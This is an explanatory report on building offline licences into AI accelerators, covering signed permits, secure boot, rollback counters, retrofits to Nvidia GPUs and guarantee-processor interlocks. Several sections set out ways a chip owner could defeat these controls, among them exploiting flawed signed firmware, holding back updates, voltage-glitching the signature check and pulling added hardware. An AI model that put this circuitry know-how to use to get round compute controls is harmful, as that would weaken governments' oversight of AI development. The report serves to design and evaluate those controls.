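# Designing AI Chips and Their Manufacture to Enforce Offline Licences

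## What an offline licence is and whom it must stop

An offline licence is a signed digital permit that allows an AI chip to do a stated amount of work. The chip checks the permit itself, without a network connection. Once it has done that work, it stops or slows drastically until its owner supplies another permit. The chips concerned are accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. A government that controlled the permits could make a smuggled or stolen accelerator nearly worthless, and countries that had agreed to limit AI development could use permits to enforce the limit on one another.

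A manufacturer can add licensing to a chip it has already designed or sold, mainly by changing the chip's low-level software, or it can build a licence check into the circuits before production starts. Building it in takes years longer, so it is only worth doing if it stops attackers that a software change would not stop. A design team therefore has to decide early who the attacker is, which requires knowing what the chip is supposed to do.

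### The parts of a licensing scheme

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides any offline licensing scheme into a licence, a meter and a throttling action, a division that Gabriel Kulp and colleagues introduced a year earlier at the RAND Corporation. The licence is a signed message that states how much work the chip may do. The meter measures that work in clock cycles, arithmetic operations, bytes moved to memory or energy drawn, many of which modern GPUs already track. When the permitted work runs out, the throttling action either shuts the chip down or cuts back some of its capability.

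A licence can be a very small file. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gives an example that contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of 10^15 clock cycles, all signed by the issuer. On a chip running at 2 gigahertz, that allowance provides 500,000 seconds of use, a little under six days.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes one full cycle for hardware that requests each licence. The chip powers on with a usage allowance of zero, so it can't do useful work. It generates and outputs a nonce, a random number used only once. The owner passes the nonce to the issuer, the body that holds the signing key. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence for that nonce and returns it through the owner. The chip checks that the signature is genuine and that the nonce is the one it just produced. If both checks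 succeed, it adds the licensed amount to its allowance. Each operation then reduces the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts the logic that the allowance controls, and the owner has to repeat the process.

The chip checks the licence offline, but the nonce still has to leave the chip and the licence has to reach it. Neither transfer needs a live link to the chip, so an owner whose data centre has no internet connection can carry both on a storage device. Each licence matches only the nonce it was issued for, so last week's licence won't work with a new nonce.

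Petrie's 2024 design does not require the chip to request each licence. The issuer sends numbered licences in advance, and the chip accepts only a number higher than any it has used before. The chip must therefore store the highest number it has used for the rest of its life, even when it loses power.

Designers also differ on what should happen when a licence expires. Petrie's chips stop working altogether. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the RAND scheme, in which an unlicensed GPU falls to 1% of its computational performance. Ten thousand chips with expired licences would then have the computing power of a hundred licensed ones, which is enough to show that the machines still function but far too little to train a leading model.

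### Signatures, firmware and fuses

The chip has to recognise a genuine licence without storing anything its owner could use to forge one. A password would not work, because the chip would need its own copy for comparison, and an owner with a good enough laboratory could read out that copy and make licences at will.

Public-key signatures avoid the problem by using a pair of mathematically related numbers. The issuer keeps one, the private key, secret and uses it with the exact text of a licence to compute a third number, the signature. The other, the public key, goes into every chip. The chip uses it to check the signature against the text, and the check passes only if the private key produced that signature for that text. Changing even one digit of the allowance makes the check fail. An owner who knows the public key, the algorithm and every past licence still can't make a new one, as long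 as nobody can work out the private key from the public key. Petrie counts quantum computers and secretly held knowledge of cryptographic weaknesses among the threats.

So the chip holds no signing secret for a thief to extract. Its public key still needs protection from overwriting, because a thief who could replace it with their own could sign licences that the chip would accept.

The same worry applies to firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip's own controllers, because an owner who could replace it could delete the licence check. Secure boot prevents this using the mathematics just described. At start-up, the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and does not start unless the signature is valid. O'Gara and colleagues point out that refusing to start is already an extreme form of throttling, and a common one on personal computers. Secure boot alone would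 still let an owner go back to firmware from before the licensing update, because that firmware also carries a genuine signature. Rollback protection prevents this with a version counter that only goes up, and the chip rejects any firmware whose version number is below the counter.

Such a counter needs memory that the owner cannot reset. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because an owner could copy its contents, use a licence, and then write the old copy back so that the licence looks unused. Signing the record does not prevent this, since the old copy has a valid signature too. In fuse memory, each bit can change only once. A pulse of current permanently alters a tiny conducting link in an eFuse, or permanently creates one in an antifuse. Every change uses up a bit, so fuses suit identity numbers and slow counters but cannot hold a tally that changes billions of times a second.

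Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, has secure boot and rollback protection, according to the product documentation that Petrie quotes. These features make a retrofit conceivable. But the 2024 firmware design stores the issuer's public key in the firmware, so anyone who steals the manufacturer's firmware-signing key, or gets an employee to misuse it, can remove the whole scheme. The 2025 design stores the public key in mask ROM, which is part of the chip's circuit pattern, so later software cannot alter it. This requires the manufacturer to plan for licensing before making the chip.

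### Why the chip stops unless someone renews its licence

An offline licence must stop the chip when no message arrives. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the device that halts a train when the driver lets go of the handle. Petrie rejects the simpler design, in which chips run freely and any that go missing are sent an "off" command, because no such signal can reliably reach a chip in an unknown place, behind physical shielding and without an internet connection. A thief can block the signal by unplugging a cable and shutting the chip behind a metal door, but with a dead man's switch, that isolation stops the chip.

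How quickly an offline licence stops a thief depends on the design. In Petrie's 2025 version, the allowance returns to zero at every power-on, so a stolen chip unplugged for transport loses its remaining allowance. In the 2024 version, the chip can store unused licences in permanent memory, so a thief can get those along with the hardware.

In return, the issuer gives up the ability to recall a licence once it has gone out, and can only decline to sign the next one. The chip then keeps running until it has used up its current allowance and any licences its owner has saved. Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri make the limit explicit in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They say that offline licensing does not imply the power to shut chips down remotely at will, and they do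 not advocate such a power.

Shorter licences reduce that delay, but they make honest owners more dependent on the issuer. Unlike a system that relies on an "off" command, a dead man's switch eventually stops every chip, including lawful ones, when communication breaks down. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to give operators time to restore contact by satellite or by carrying storage devices. Petrie also describes a worse case, in which someone destroys every copy of the issuer's private key and all the chips that depend on it stop permanently.

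### Export controls and the origin of the proposal

The proposal grew out of American export policy. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. When it tightened the rules a year later, it also asked for ideas for hardware features that could limit the training of large AI models, and suggested that chips with such features might be exempt from the controls.

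Two reports took this up in January 2024. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, came out on 8 January and proposed a hardened security processor on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The processor would block the chip from operating without current firmware and, where the rules required one, a periodically renewed operating licence. Ten days later, Kulp and colleagues at RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, whose subtitle names the export-control categories from which compliant chips might be exempted. Petrie's firmware design came out that April.

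Smuggling made the idea urgent. Under the existing rules, an exporter checks the buyer against an official blacklist. CNAS's working paper notes that setting up a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days, while investigators may need years to expose one. It recounts a case in which a smuggler founded a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors and then shipped them to China.

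Licences alone would not have stopped this smuggling, because the shell company could have kept applying for them as though the chips were still in Malaysia. But it would have had to repeat the lie at every renewal, and a regulator who found the racks empty could have refused the next licence, leaving the buyers with chips that no longer worked. Under export controls alone, the same discovery comes too late to affect the chips.

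Large-scale smuggling still undermines export controls, according to *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Licensing has also spread beyond export policy. Of the eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), three include firmware-based offline licensing.

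### The attacker and the 10,000-chip criterion

Most chip security protects the owner of a machine from outsiders. Here the owner may be the attacker, with the chip on a workbench and no shortage of time. Commercial security features are not typically built for that, as CNAS's January report acknowledges, and how much hardening they need depends on the opponent. Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish three levels, which O'Gara and colleagues adopt:

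| Setting | What attackers will spend | Attitude to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Little | Very averse |
| Covertly adversarial | Substantial resources | Still want to avoid it |
| Openly adversarial | Very significant resources | Indifferent |

A cloud company with a lawful business to lose might belong in the top row, and a government that has openly broken an agreement in the bottom one. They differ not only in money but also in how much they fear inspection, and a seal that reveals tampering deters only attackers who fear the next inspection. Ansari nonetheless argues that the right standard is tamper evidence, as in nuclear inspections, rather than absolute tamper-proofing. This seems right for declared data centres under a treaty. The argument is much weaker for smuggled chips, because no inspector knows where they are and their only protection is what is built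 into them.

Petrie says the design must prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. The main opponent is a well-funded group outside government, such as a secret project with a billion dollars and hardware expertise. The more ambitious goal is to stop a state that attacks openly, possibly with its own people working on the chip's design and manufacture.

The number matters because a handful of unlocked chips does not produce a leading AI model. O'Gara and colleagues put typical training clusters at the frontier above 100,000 H100s. What counts, then, is the cost of unlocking chips in bulk. Suppose an attack costs F to develop and then c for each chip. Unlocking N chips costs

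F + N × c

One hypothetical attack is physical and costs $1 million to develop, then $100,000 per chip in microscope time, skilled labour and ruined parts. Another exploits a software flaw that costs $20 million to find and $10 per chip to use.

| Chips unlocked | Physical attack | Software attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.1 million | $20 million |
| 10,000 | $1,001 million | $20.1 million |

On a single chip, the software attack looks about eighteen times as expensive as the physical one. Across 10,000 chips it is about fifty times cheaper, while the physical attack uses the whole budget of Petrie's billion-dollar project. A reviewer who considered only the cost of breaking one chip would therefore rank the two attacks in the wrong order. Time also favours the software attack at this scale. If each physical edit occupied one machine for a day, 10,000 chips would take 27 machine-years. If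 half the attempts destroyed the chip, the attacker would need 20,000 chips to start with.

A designer therefore cannot tolerate attacks where c is close to zero. For example, anyone with a leaked issuer key can sign licences for every chip that trusts it, and a licence that isn't tied to a particular chip can work on thousands. Petrie also warns that a flaw in a signed firmware release stays exploitable indefinitely on any chip that has not moved past that release. By contrast, an attack that needs delicate physical work on each chip can succeed in a laboratory without defeating the scheme.

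The 10,000 figure is a judgement, and it may be too high. The Malaysian shipment falls well below it, but five shipments of that size would exceed it. CNAS's working paper notes that the amount of hardware needed for a given dangerous capability falls as chips and algorithms improve, so a threshold that looks safe when engineers fix the design may be too high once the chips are in use. Inspectors also cannot easily find clusters below the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-class chips, but may miss smaller ones.

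### What manufacturers have shipped so far

As of early December 2026, no accelerator on the market is publicly known to enforce licences signed by a regulator. Nvidia has opposed built-in controls that could disable its products remotely. It wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

Nvidia has deployed location checking. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Makes Foreign Neoclouds Track GPUs With Fleet Intelligence*, reports that the company will require neoclouds (newer, specialised cloud providers) outside the United States to verify the identity and location of their GPUs with its Fleet Intelligence software. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system covers more than 100,000 GPUs and infers location from server telemetry and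 communication delays. This can reveal a missing chip, but that is different from making a chip stop when its permitted work runs out.

The closest commercial product to an offline licence is Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licences that unlock certain functions of a chip. It shows that a chipmaker can sell hardware whose functions depend on a licence, but these licences serve Intel's business and are not evidence that the lock would survive a billion-dollar attack. For accelerators, Ansari's April 2026 review rates both on-chip metering and hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

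## What a firmware update or added parts can do for current Nvidia GPUs

Nvidia can add a licence check to existing GPUs through new firmware, or somebody can attach a part that does the checking. Either should be quicker than waiting for a new chip, and a firmware update could reach GPUs already in racks. It is much less clear that either would stop an owner who wants to run 10,000 chips without permission.

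### The firmware design, step by step

Petrie's 2024 firmware design is meant to be the simplest licensing scheme that a manufacturer might deploy within a year. Once the chip has passed secure boot, the firmware works through a short loop:

1. It looks in permanent memory for an unused licence. Ideally the owner can store several there, so that work doesn't stop each time one runs out.
2. It checks that the device ID in the licence matches the chip's own ID, that the licence ID is higher than any the chip has used before, that the allowance is a sensible number (a negative one fails), and that the issuer's signature is genuine.
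3. If no licence passes, it returns an error, asks for more licences and does no computation.
4. If a licence passes, it records the licence ID as used and then adds the allowance to the meter.
5. It reduces the meter as clock cycles go by. At zero, the chip halts and the loop starts again.

In the fourth step, the firmware has to do the recording before it adds the allowance. Otherwise, an owner who could block the recording could use the same licence again.

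Turning the chip off wastes the rest of the current licence. To keep the remainder, the firmware would need non-volatile memory that it could rewrite but the owner could not.

Petrie does not tie the design to a particular chip or choose a processor to run the loop. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, report that each Nvidia GPU has an estimated 10 to 40 small management cores. Some of them power the GPU System Processor, which is the obvious candidate for running the loop. It can reach everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers, so code running there could certainly stop the chip, but an attacker who took control of the processor could just as certainly restart it.

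### What the H100 already has

The design needs signed firmware with rollback protection, permanent memory that the owner can't easily alter, and a device ID that is just as hard to change. Petrie also wants redundant meters and some form of tamper protection, but ranks them lower.

Signed firmware is the best documented of these. NVIDIA's product brief for one version of the H100 (NVIDIA, 2022) lists secure boot as supported. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), adds that once the firmware has loaded, the hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset. Hopper is the generation that includes the H100, and Blackwell is its successor. The white paper also describes an identity key fused onto each GPU, which could tie a licence to one chip.

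The evidence for secure memory is more indirect. Petrie inferred it from the H100's rollback protection, which needs somewhere safe to keep the version counter. The inference is reasonable, but the product brief that Petrie quotes attributes the rollback protection to a component called the CEC, which is not part of the GPU. *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, an Nvidia customer notice about the generation before Hopper, describes the CEC as an external chip that adds to the security built into the GPU. Because the CEC was in short supply, Nvidia offered six Ampere models both with and without it.

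Those Ampere GPUs evidently work without a CEC. If the H100's version counter is in the CEC too, a licence record kept next to it would be outside the GPU, on a circuit board the attacker owns. The attacker could try to interfere with the connection between the two chips, or replace the CEC. Such a record might still meet Petrie's requirement, but it would be less secure than the phrase "secure memory on the H100" suggests.

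### Blackwell and Rubin

Hopper and Blackwell GPUs also have a stronger basis for secure boot than earlier ones, a dedicated security processor described in the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. The processor starts as soon as the GPU has power, running code from read-only memory that can't be changed. It checks the signature on a second piece of firmware, which then checks and loads the firmware of the GPU System Processor. On Ampere, the driver on the host computer had to coordinate several stages to load that firmware, but on the newer chips it sends one message and waits for the answer.

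A licence check in the GPU System Processor's firmware would therefore depend on a chain of signatures that begins in the silicon. This seems largely unchanged on Blackwell. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, a single Blackwell GPU proves its identity and firmware to an outside party by the same procedure as a Hopper GPU. For Rubin, the generation now in full production, NVIDIA advertises confidential computing across a whole rack of 72 GPUs.

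Confidential computing is a mode that encrypts a customer's data so that the company operating the machine cannot read it. It is the closest thing on these chips to a defence against the person in charge of the hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that it covers software attacks, rollback attacks and basic physical attacks, but they explicitly exclude sophisticated physical attacks. The customer also has to choose to turn the mode on, and a smuggler would have no reason to do that.

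Much of the detail a licensing team would need is not public. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to reconstruct parts of the architecture by examining drivers and the messages between components, because Nvidia's documents barely mention those parts. Petrie likewise could not tell how much free space the H100's secure memory has.

### Old firmware that still passes the check

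Rollback protection rejects only releases numbered below the chip's version counter. Under the rule in NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*, which covers automotive chips, any signed release with an equal or higher number still runs. Petrie assumes that accelerators follow the same rule.

Suppose a chip's counter stands at 5, and release 6 has a flaw that lets the owner skip the licence check. Nvidia repairs the flaw in release 7, but the chip keeps accepting release 6 until something moves the counter to 7, because release 6 has a genuine signature and 6 is higher than 5. An owner who wants to use the flaw can avoid installing release 7. According to NVIDIA's *Known Issues*, administrators of the DGX B200, a Blackwell server, have to download new firmware themselves.

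Even installing the repaired release may not be enough. NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* describes the company's Jetson modules, small computers for robots and similar devices. One of their main version counters does not advance in the field unless the customer has first burned a separate opt-in fuse. That default is sensible when the feature protects the customer, but it would be unsuitable for licensing, where the customer might want to go back to the flawed release.

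The rule also lets an attacker wait for a flawed release. A chip whose counter is at 5 will accept release 9 when it comes out two years later, even if that release has flaws. Someone with many expired chips therefore needs only one exploitable flaw in any release that Nvidia ever signs for that model from version 5 onwards.

Petrie's countermeasure is attestation, in which the chip signs a report about its own state with a private key that never leaves it. Before granting another licence, the issuer could demand a report showing that the counter has moved. This should make lawful owners keep their chips up to date, because they need the next licence. It can't make an owner update if they already have a working exploit and no longer need licences, so the repair has to reach the chips before the attacker finds the flaw.

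GPUs that Nvidia has already sold start out in this position. Their counters were set before licensing was introduced, so their owners can keep running pre-licensing firmware indefinitely. Petrie suggests that governments could require owners to install the update, or make it a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. A cloud company would probably comply, but a smuggler who already has the chips would not, so a retrofit would not restrict those chips. The licensing firmware is mainly useful on new chips that leave the factory with it installed and the counter already advanced.

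Flawed firmware for these GPUs has reached customers. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-23301* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a misconfiguration of the start-up firmware, up to version 1.7.1 on Hopper systems and 1.2.0 on Blackwell systems, that could let an attacker set an unsafe level of debugging access. Nvidia rated the flaw medium, at 4.2 out of 10, and listed denial of service as the likely harm, so this is not evidence that anyone could have used it to defeat a licence. Unsafe debugging access is still worrying for offline licensing, because the attacker would be the chip's owner.

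Nvidia restricts firmware downgrades in at least some cases. According to its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, customers who use confidential computing with Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later cannot go back to 1.7.1 or earlier. Version 1.7.1 is the last with the debugging flaw, although Nvidia does not give the flaw as the reason. The restriction does not affect systems that never moved to 1.8.0 or later.

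Attackers can also bypass secure boot physically. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack that replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check. On a chip without defences against this, the check can pass when it should fail. Designers can make the attack harder by having the chip repeat the check and compare the results. The attacker also has to repeat the work on each machine.

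### How many licences the fuses can record

Petrie prefers to keep the record of used licences in spare fuse memory, but guesses that only tens or hundreds of bits are unused.

Fuse bits can't count in ordinary binary because a burned bit never changes back. Going from 1 to 2 means changing 01 to 10, which would require the last digit to return to 0. Nvidia's field-updatable counters therefore work like a tally, burning one more bit for each step, so a hundred spare bits can record a hundred licences.

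If the chip is to last five years, or about 1,826 days, each licence has to cover

1,826 ÷ 100 ≈ 18 days

The answer depends heavily on a number that nobody outside Nvidia seems to know:

| Spare fuse bits | Days each licence must last over five years |
|---|---|
| 10 | 183 |
| 100 | 18 |
| 128 | 14 |
| 300 | 6 |

The 128 in the table comes from Nvidia's Jetson modules, where four fuse fields of 32 bits allow 128 version updates. The figure is real, but it is for a different kind of chip, and those bits are meant for counting firmware versions. According to the Jetson documentation, there aren't enough fuses to give every piece of start-up firmware its own counter, so Nvidia keeps most of the version numbers in one signed file and uses fuses only for the version of that file. This saves fuses when many numbers change together, but it would not help a licence record, which has to change every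 time the owner uses a licence.

An issuer who discovers an empty rack would have to wait up to 18 days for the chips to stop, or longer if the owner has saved licences. An 18-day wait would be tolerable for export controls, but with only ten spare bits the wait would be six months, long enough to complete a serious training run.

Restarts use up the bits faster, because turning the chip off discards the rest of the licence and the next start requires another bit. A data centre that cut power to its GPUs once a week would use up 260 bits on each one in five years. Short licences also use up the bits faster. At the H100's top listed clock speed of 1,755 megahertz, Petrie's example licence of 10^15 cycles lasts about six and a half days, so a hundred of them would run out in less than two years of continuous use.

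In Petrie's fallback, the chip requests each licence with a fresh nonce, as in the 2025 design, so it doesn't need the record. This makes the system more complicated, but it is probably the only version worth building if there are only tens of spare fuses.

### The mining limiter and AI-assisted attackers

Nvidia has tried before to restrict what customers do with its GPUs. In 2021 it began selling gaming cards that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining, hoping to leave more cards for gamers. Nvidia soon accidentally lifted the limit with a test driver, and over the following year or so independent programmers recovered first some and then all of the lost speed.

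Petrie mentions the limiter only to argue that licensing should be easier to program, since a licence check doesn't have to tell one kind of work from another. That is a fair point, and it removes the weakness that the independent programmers mostly exploited, but it doesn't address the accidental release. Firmware licensing depends on the manufacturer never signing a version that omits or breaks the check during the product's whole life, and Nvidia failed to meet that standard early on with its limiter. The limiter's opponents were miners hoping to earn a little more per card, and a billion-dollar project would try harder than they did to get around a licence check.

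AI has since made software attacks cheaper. By 2026, AI models could find and exploit serious software flaws with little human help, and firmware is software. In the earlier example of a software attack, the flaw cost $20 million to find and $10 per chip to use. If AI cut the cost of finding it a hundredfold, to $200,000, unlocking 10,000 chips would cost $300,000, or $30 each, a tiny fraction of the price of a data-centre GPU. The physical attack in the same example would still cost about a billion dollars, because most of that is for microscope time and ruined parts.

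Nvidia can use the same models to search its firmware before release, and should be able to do so more effectively than outsiders because it has the source code and the chip designs. Petrie and Aarne add that Nvidia appears to have formally verified the security logic on some of its small cores, meaning it proved mathematically that the code meets its specification. The licence check itself is simple enough for this kind of proof, but a mistake anywhere in the start-up chain or in the GPU System Processor's firmware could be enough to get around it.

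Better bug-finding normally favours defenders in the long run because users install the repairs, but the users who matter most for licensing won't install them. If AI tools find flaws in a released version and Nvidia repairs them, lawful owners become safer, but anyone holding unpatched chips may learn what to look for by comparing the old firmware with the new. The best time to use these tools is therefore before the first licensing release leaves the factory. Petrie recommended independent testers and a paid bug-reporting programme in 2024, and both now look more like preconditions for release.

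A firmware lock would still inconvenience thieves and small resellers, and it would give the issuer some practice in running a licensing system. But it would be unwise to rely on it for long against a well-funded group.

### Adding a part to the server

A government also can't install licensing firmware on Nvidia's GPUs without Nvidia's help, because secure boot accepts only code that Nvidia has signed. One reason to add hardware is to avoid that dependence. Petrie and Aarne wrote their study for ARIA, a British government research agency, and looked for parts that a third party could make. Their central component is a small, openly documented "guarantee processor". It monitors what the accelerator does and can enforce rules on it. They were mainly interested in letting developers prove how they use their chips, but the same processor could check licences.

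A guarantee processor could go on a card in a spare slot. Nvidia's NVL72 racks, which hold 72 Blackwell GPUs, have eight slots for storage drives in each tray, and operators may not fill them all. Nvidia lets other companies' devices read GPU memory directly over the kind of connection these slots use, so the processor could inspect the work in progress. Petrie and Aarne warn that the data passes through several other components on the way, and a capable attacker might falsify it. They also note that Nvidia's confidential-computing mode blocks this kind of access by outside devices, so Nvidia might still have to change that mode.

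Another option is to replace the management controller, the small computer that administrators use to monitor and control a server remotely. In NVL72 racks, it sits on a plug-in module that is mostly compatible with an open standard. Replacing the controller would hardly affect performance, and it already has access to power readings. However, the accelerator's data doesn't flow through it, so it depends on what other parts report.

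Management controllers also offer weak protection against the owner of a smuggled server. heise online's *Various attacks on Nvidia's Hopper AI architecture conceivable* covers a high-severity flaw in the controller of eight-GPU Hopper systems that could let malicious code onto the machine. To exploit it, an attacker already needed administrator rights on the server's main management controller. That requirement limits the risk for most customers, but the owner of a smuggled server has those rights from the first day.

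The network card is the most promising of the three. It carries the traffic between servers, so a guarantee processor there would have direct access to the data and could cut it off. Petrie and Aarne point out that Amazon already fits its own network cards in NVL72 systems and uses such cards to keep its customers separate. Nvidia's cards also have some protection against old firmware. According to NVIDIA's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes*, the company does not support downgrading that model past a certain release.

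Blocking the network cards would hurt a large training run, but it would not turn the GPUs off. The 72 GPUs in a rack communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection, which bypasses the network card. A cluster of ten thousand GPUs would be split into about 139 separate racks, each still able to run or fine-tune sizeable models.

The owner could take the licensing card out and put an ordinary one in. Amazon's substitution is good evidence both that a third party can supply a licensing card and that the rack will work with a different one. The owner could also remove anything in a spare slot, without needing a replacement. Petrie and Aarne accept that added hardware may be easier to separate from the accelerator than a circuit on the chip. Anyone who diverts GPUs between the factory and the workshop that fits the extra part also gets them without a lock.

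To prevent this, the GPU would have to refuse to run unless it detected the licensing part. That takes new GPU firmware, which again needs Nvidia's signature and again faces the problem of old releases. Petrie and Aarne instead propose sealing the accelerator and the added part in an enclosure, so that nobody can separate them without leaving evidence or disabling the chip. This could work fairly well in a declared data centre, where an inspector can check the seals and count the cards. Without an enclosure, added parts offer almost no protection once the hardware has disappeared.

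### Six months, on paper

In April 2024, Petrie estimated that a firmware-only proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version about six months. On that schedule, a company that started immediately could have had the robust version by the end of the year.

Thirty-two months later, no such product is publicly known. Petrie and Aarne mention a more modest prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of an accelerator's power use. These measurements could help show what kind of work the chip is doing, but they do not stop it when its licence expires. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) still lists operating licences for current chips only as a possibility, through firmware updates and secure boot.

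This is weak evidence that Petrie was wrong about the engineering. The estimate was rough, as Petrie acknowledged, because the relevant details of the chips are not public, and Nvidia, the only company that has those details and can sign the firmware, opposes the idea. Three months could be about right for a team inside Nvidia, but it could also be far too short if the H100 has only a dozen spare fuses or if they are on the wrong chip.

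In 2025 Petrie still called firmware the fastest way to deploy an off-switch. But in the same paper Petrie warned that a sophisticated physical attack could defeat it at a single point of failure, and proposed building the lock into the next generation of chips.

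## Building the check into one protected processor

The most direct way to build a lock into a new chip is with one protected processor that controls whether the rest of the chip may run. The security module that CNAS proposed in January 2024 works this way, blocking the chip unless its firmware and any required licence are current. Apple's Secure Enclave, already in iPhones and MacBooks, is similar. According to CNAS's later working paper, it lets only legitimate firmware and operating systems run, which helps to deter theft.

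The retrofit's worst weakness is that the licence check is part of the GPU's ordinary firmware, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in that firmware could remove the check. A separate module with its own circuits and firmware could fix this, as long as it could stop the chip in a way that the GPU's firmware can't override.

Petrie and Aarne would also write a minimum firmware version into every licence. Suppose release 6 has a flaw and release 7 repairs it. The issuer's next licences require release 7, so a chip still running release 6 stops working when its current licence runs out, even if its owner has been exploiting the flaw. The module's own firmware could still have flaws, but it does far less than the GPU's, so it should have fewer.

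CNAS thought chipmakers could add most of the missing parts with moderate effort, and that protection against tampering would be the hard part. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes one gap in Blackwell GPUs, whose memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected mode of the host computer's CPU. This is a poor basis for a licence because the owner chooses the host computer. The standard calls for a root of trust inside the accelerator, which is a component that has its own identity and keys and that the rest of the chip's security depends on. Such features take years to develop, so anyone who wants them has to approach the chipmaker before the architecture is settled.

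### What a guarantee processor can see and block

A security module controls only whether the chip may run, while a guarantee processor also examines what the chip is running. An issuer could therefore license particular kinds of work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the companion to Petrie and Aarne's study, includes an option to require a licence only for computations with specific technical properties. An owner might then run small jobs without a licence but need one for a large training run.

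Petrie and Aarne list five sources of information for the processor. The accelerator's high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the silicon die that does the computing, contains the model and its intermediate results. The instructions sent to the accelerator show what work it is supposed to do, and network traffic shows which accelerators are working together. Performance counters and power readings are cruder, but power readings are difficult to fake without physical changes. An attacker disguising a workload would have to make all five sources agree.

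The instructions are only good evidence if the accelerator carries them out as written. To test this, the guarantee processor could repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be fast enough to check one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip, which requires about 0.5% of the chip's computing power. Checking a licence takes far less, since it needs only one signature verification and a counter.

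The processor could control the accelerator by refusing to load instructions, holding back data or limiting its power supply. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an earlier report on the same idea, consider the case where nothing the accelerator reports can be trusted. The processor could still control all the information entering and leaving the chip and count its own clock cycles, which is enough for a simple time-based licence.

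### One transfer that goes through and one that doesn't

For this to work, the accelerator must have no other way to send or receive data. Petrie and Aarne therefore put a component they call an interlock on the main data path, so that all data and instructions pass through it. The guarantee processor can then treat the accelerator as a black box, so Nvidia would not have to reveal how its chip works, and a hidden flaw inside the chip would not open another route for the data. Galois, a company working on a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, proposed a similar design, in which a small trusted processor keeps its own memory and power control separate from an untrusted main processor.

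Suppose accelerator A has finished its part of a training step and has to send the result to accelerator B in another server. Both have current licences. With Petrie and Aarne's protocol for connecting a cluster, plus a licence check, the transfer would go roughly like this:

1. Before the job starts, the operator declares which accelerators will exchange data. A's guarantee processor finds B on the list and looks up B's public key.
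2. A's guarantee processor generates a random session key, encrypts it with B's public key and sends it. Only B's guarantee processor can decrypt it.
3. Accelerator A writes its result into a buffer in the interlock. The guarantee processor confirms that A's licence is current and that B is an approved destination.
4. Encryption circuits in A's interlock encrypt the result with the session key and send it out.
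5. B's interlock decrypts the result, confirms that nobody has altered it and passes it to accelerator B.

If accelerator A's licence runs out before the next training step ends, A still writes its next result into the buffer, but the licence check in step 3 fails and the interlock doesn't forward the result. The interlock also stops passing new data and instructions to A. A may go on calculating for a while with what is already in its memory, but its results can't get out, so they are useless to its owner. This works even if the attacker controls A's own firmware.

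The interlock could also block a transfer when A's licence is current but the destination is not on the approved list. The unapproved machine has no session key, so even someone who tapped the cable would get only encrypted data.

An interlock that treats the accelerator as a black box can monitor its inputs and outputs but can't directly observe the computation in between. This hardly matters for a licence that expires on a set date or after a set number of cycles. If the licence covers only certain kinds of work, the guarantee processor has to rely on what the accelerator reports or repeat some of the calculations.

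### Where to put the processor

Petrie and Aarne consider several places for the interlock, from the main die out to the network card. The closer it is to the computing circuits, the more it can monitor and the less time it has to act. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring GPUs over NVLink, and 128 gigabytes a second over the PCIe connection that leads to the wider network.

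| Place | Security | Access to data | Latency | Help needed from the chip designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main die | Best, because signals stay inside the chip | Potentially everything, including internal state | Very little delay is tolerable | Extensive, and years in advance |
| Chiplet (a separate die in the same package) | Good, but someone has to add it during assembly | Whatever passes between it and the main die | Little delay is tolerable, and space is tight | A connection on the main die and a new package |
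| Memory stack | Good, because the stacks are hard to make and replace | The model and intermediate results | Very little delay is tolerable | Some, plus extensive help from the memory maker |
| Circuit board | Weaker, because the wiring is easier to reach | Traffic that leaves the package | More delay is tolerable | A new board and a way to pair the two chips |
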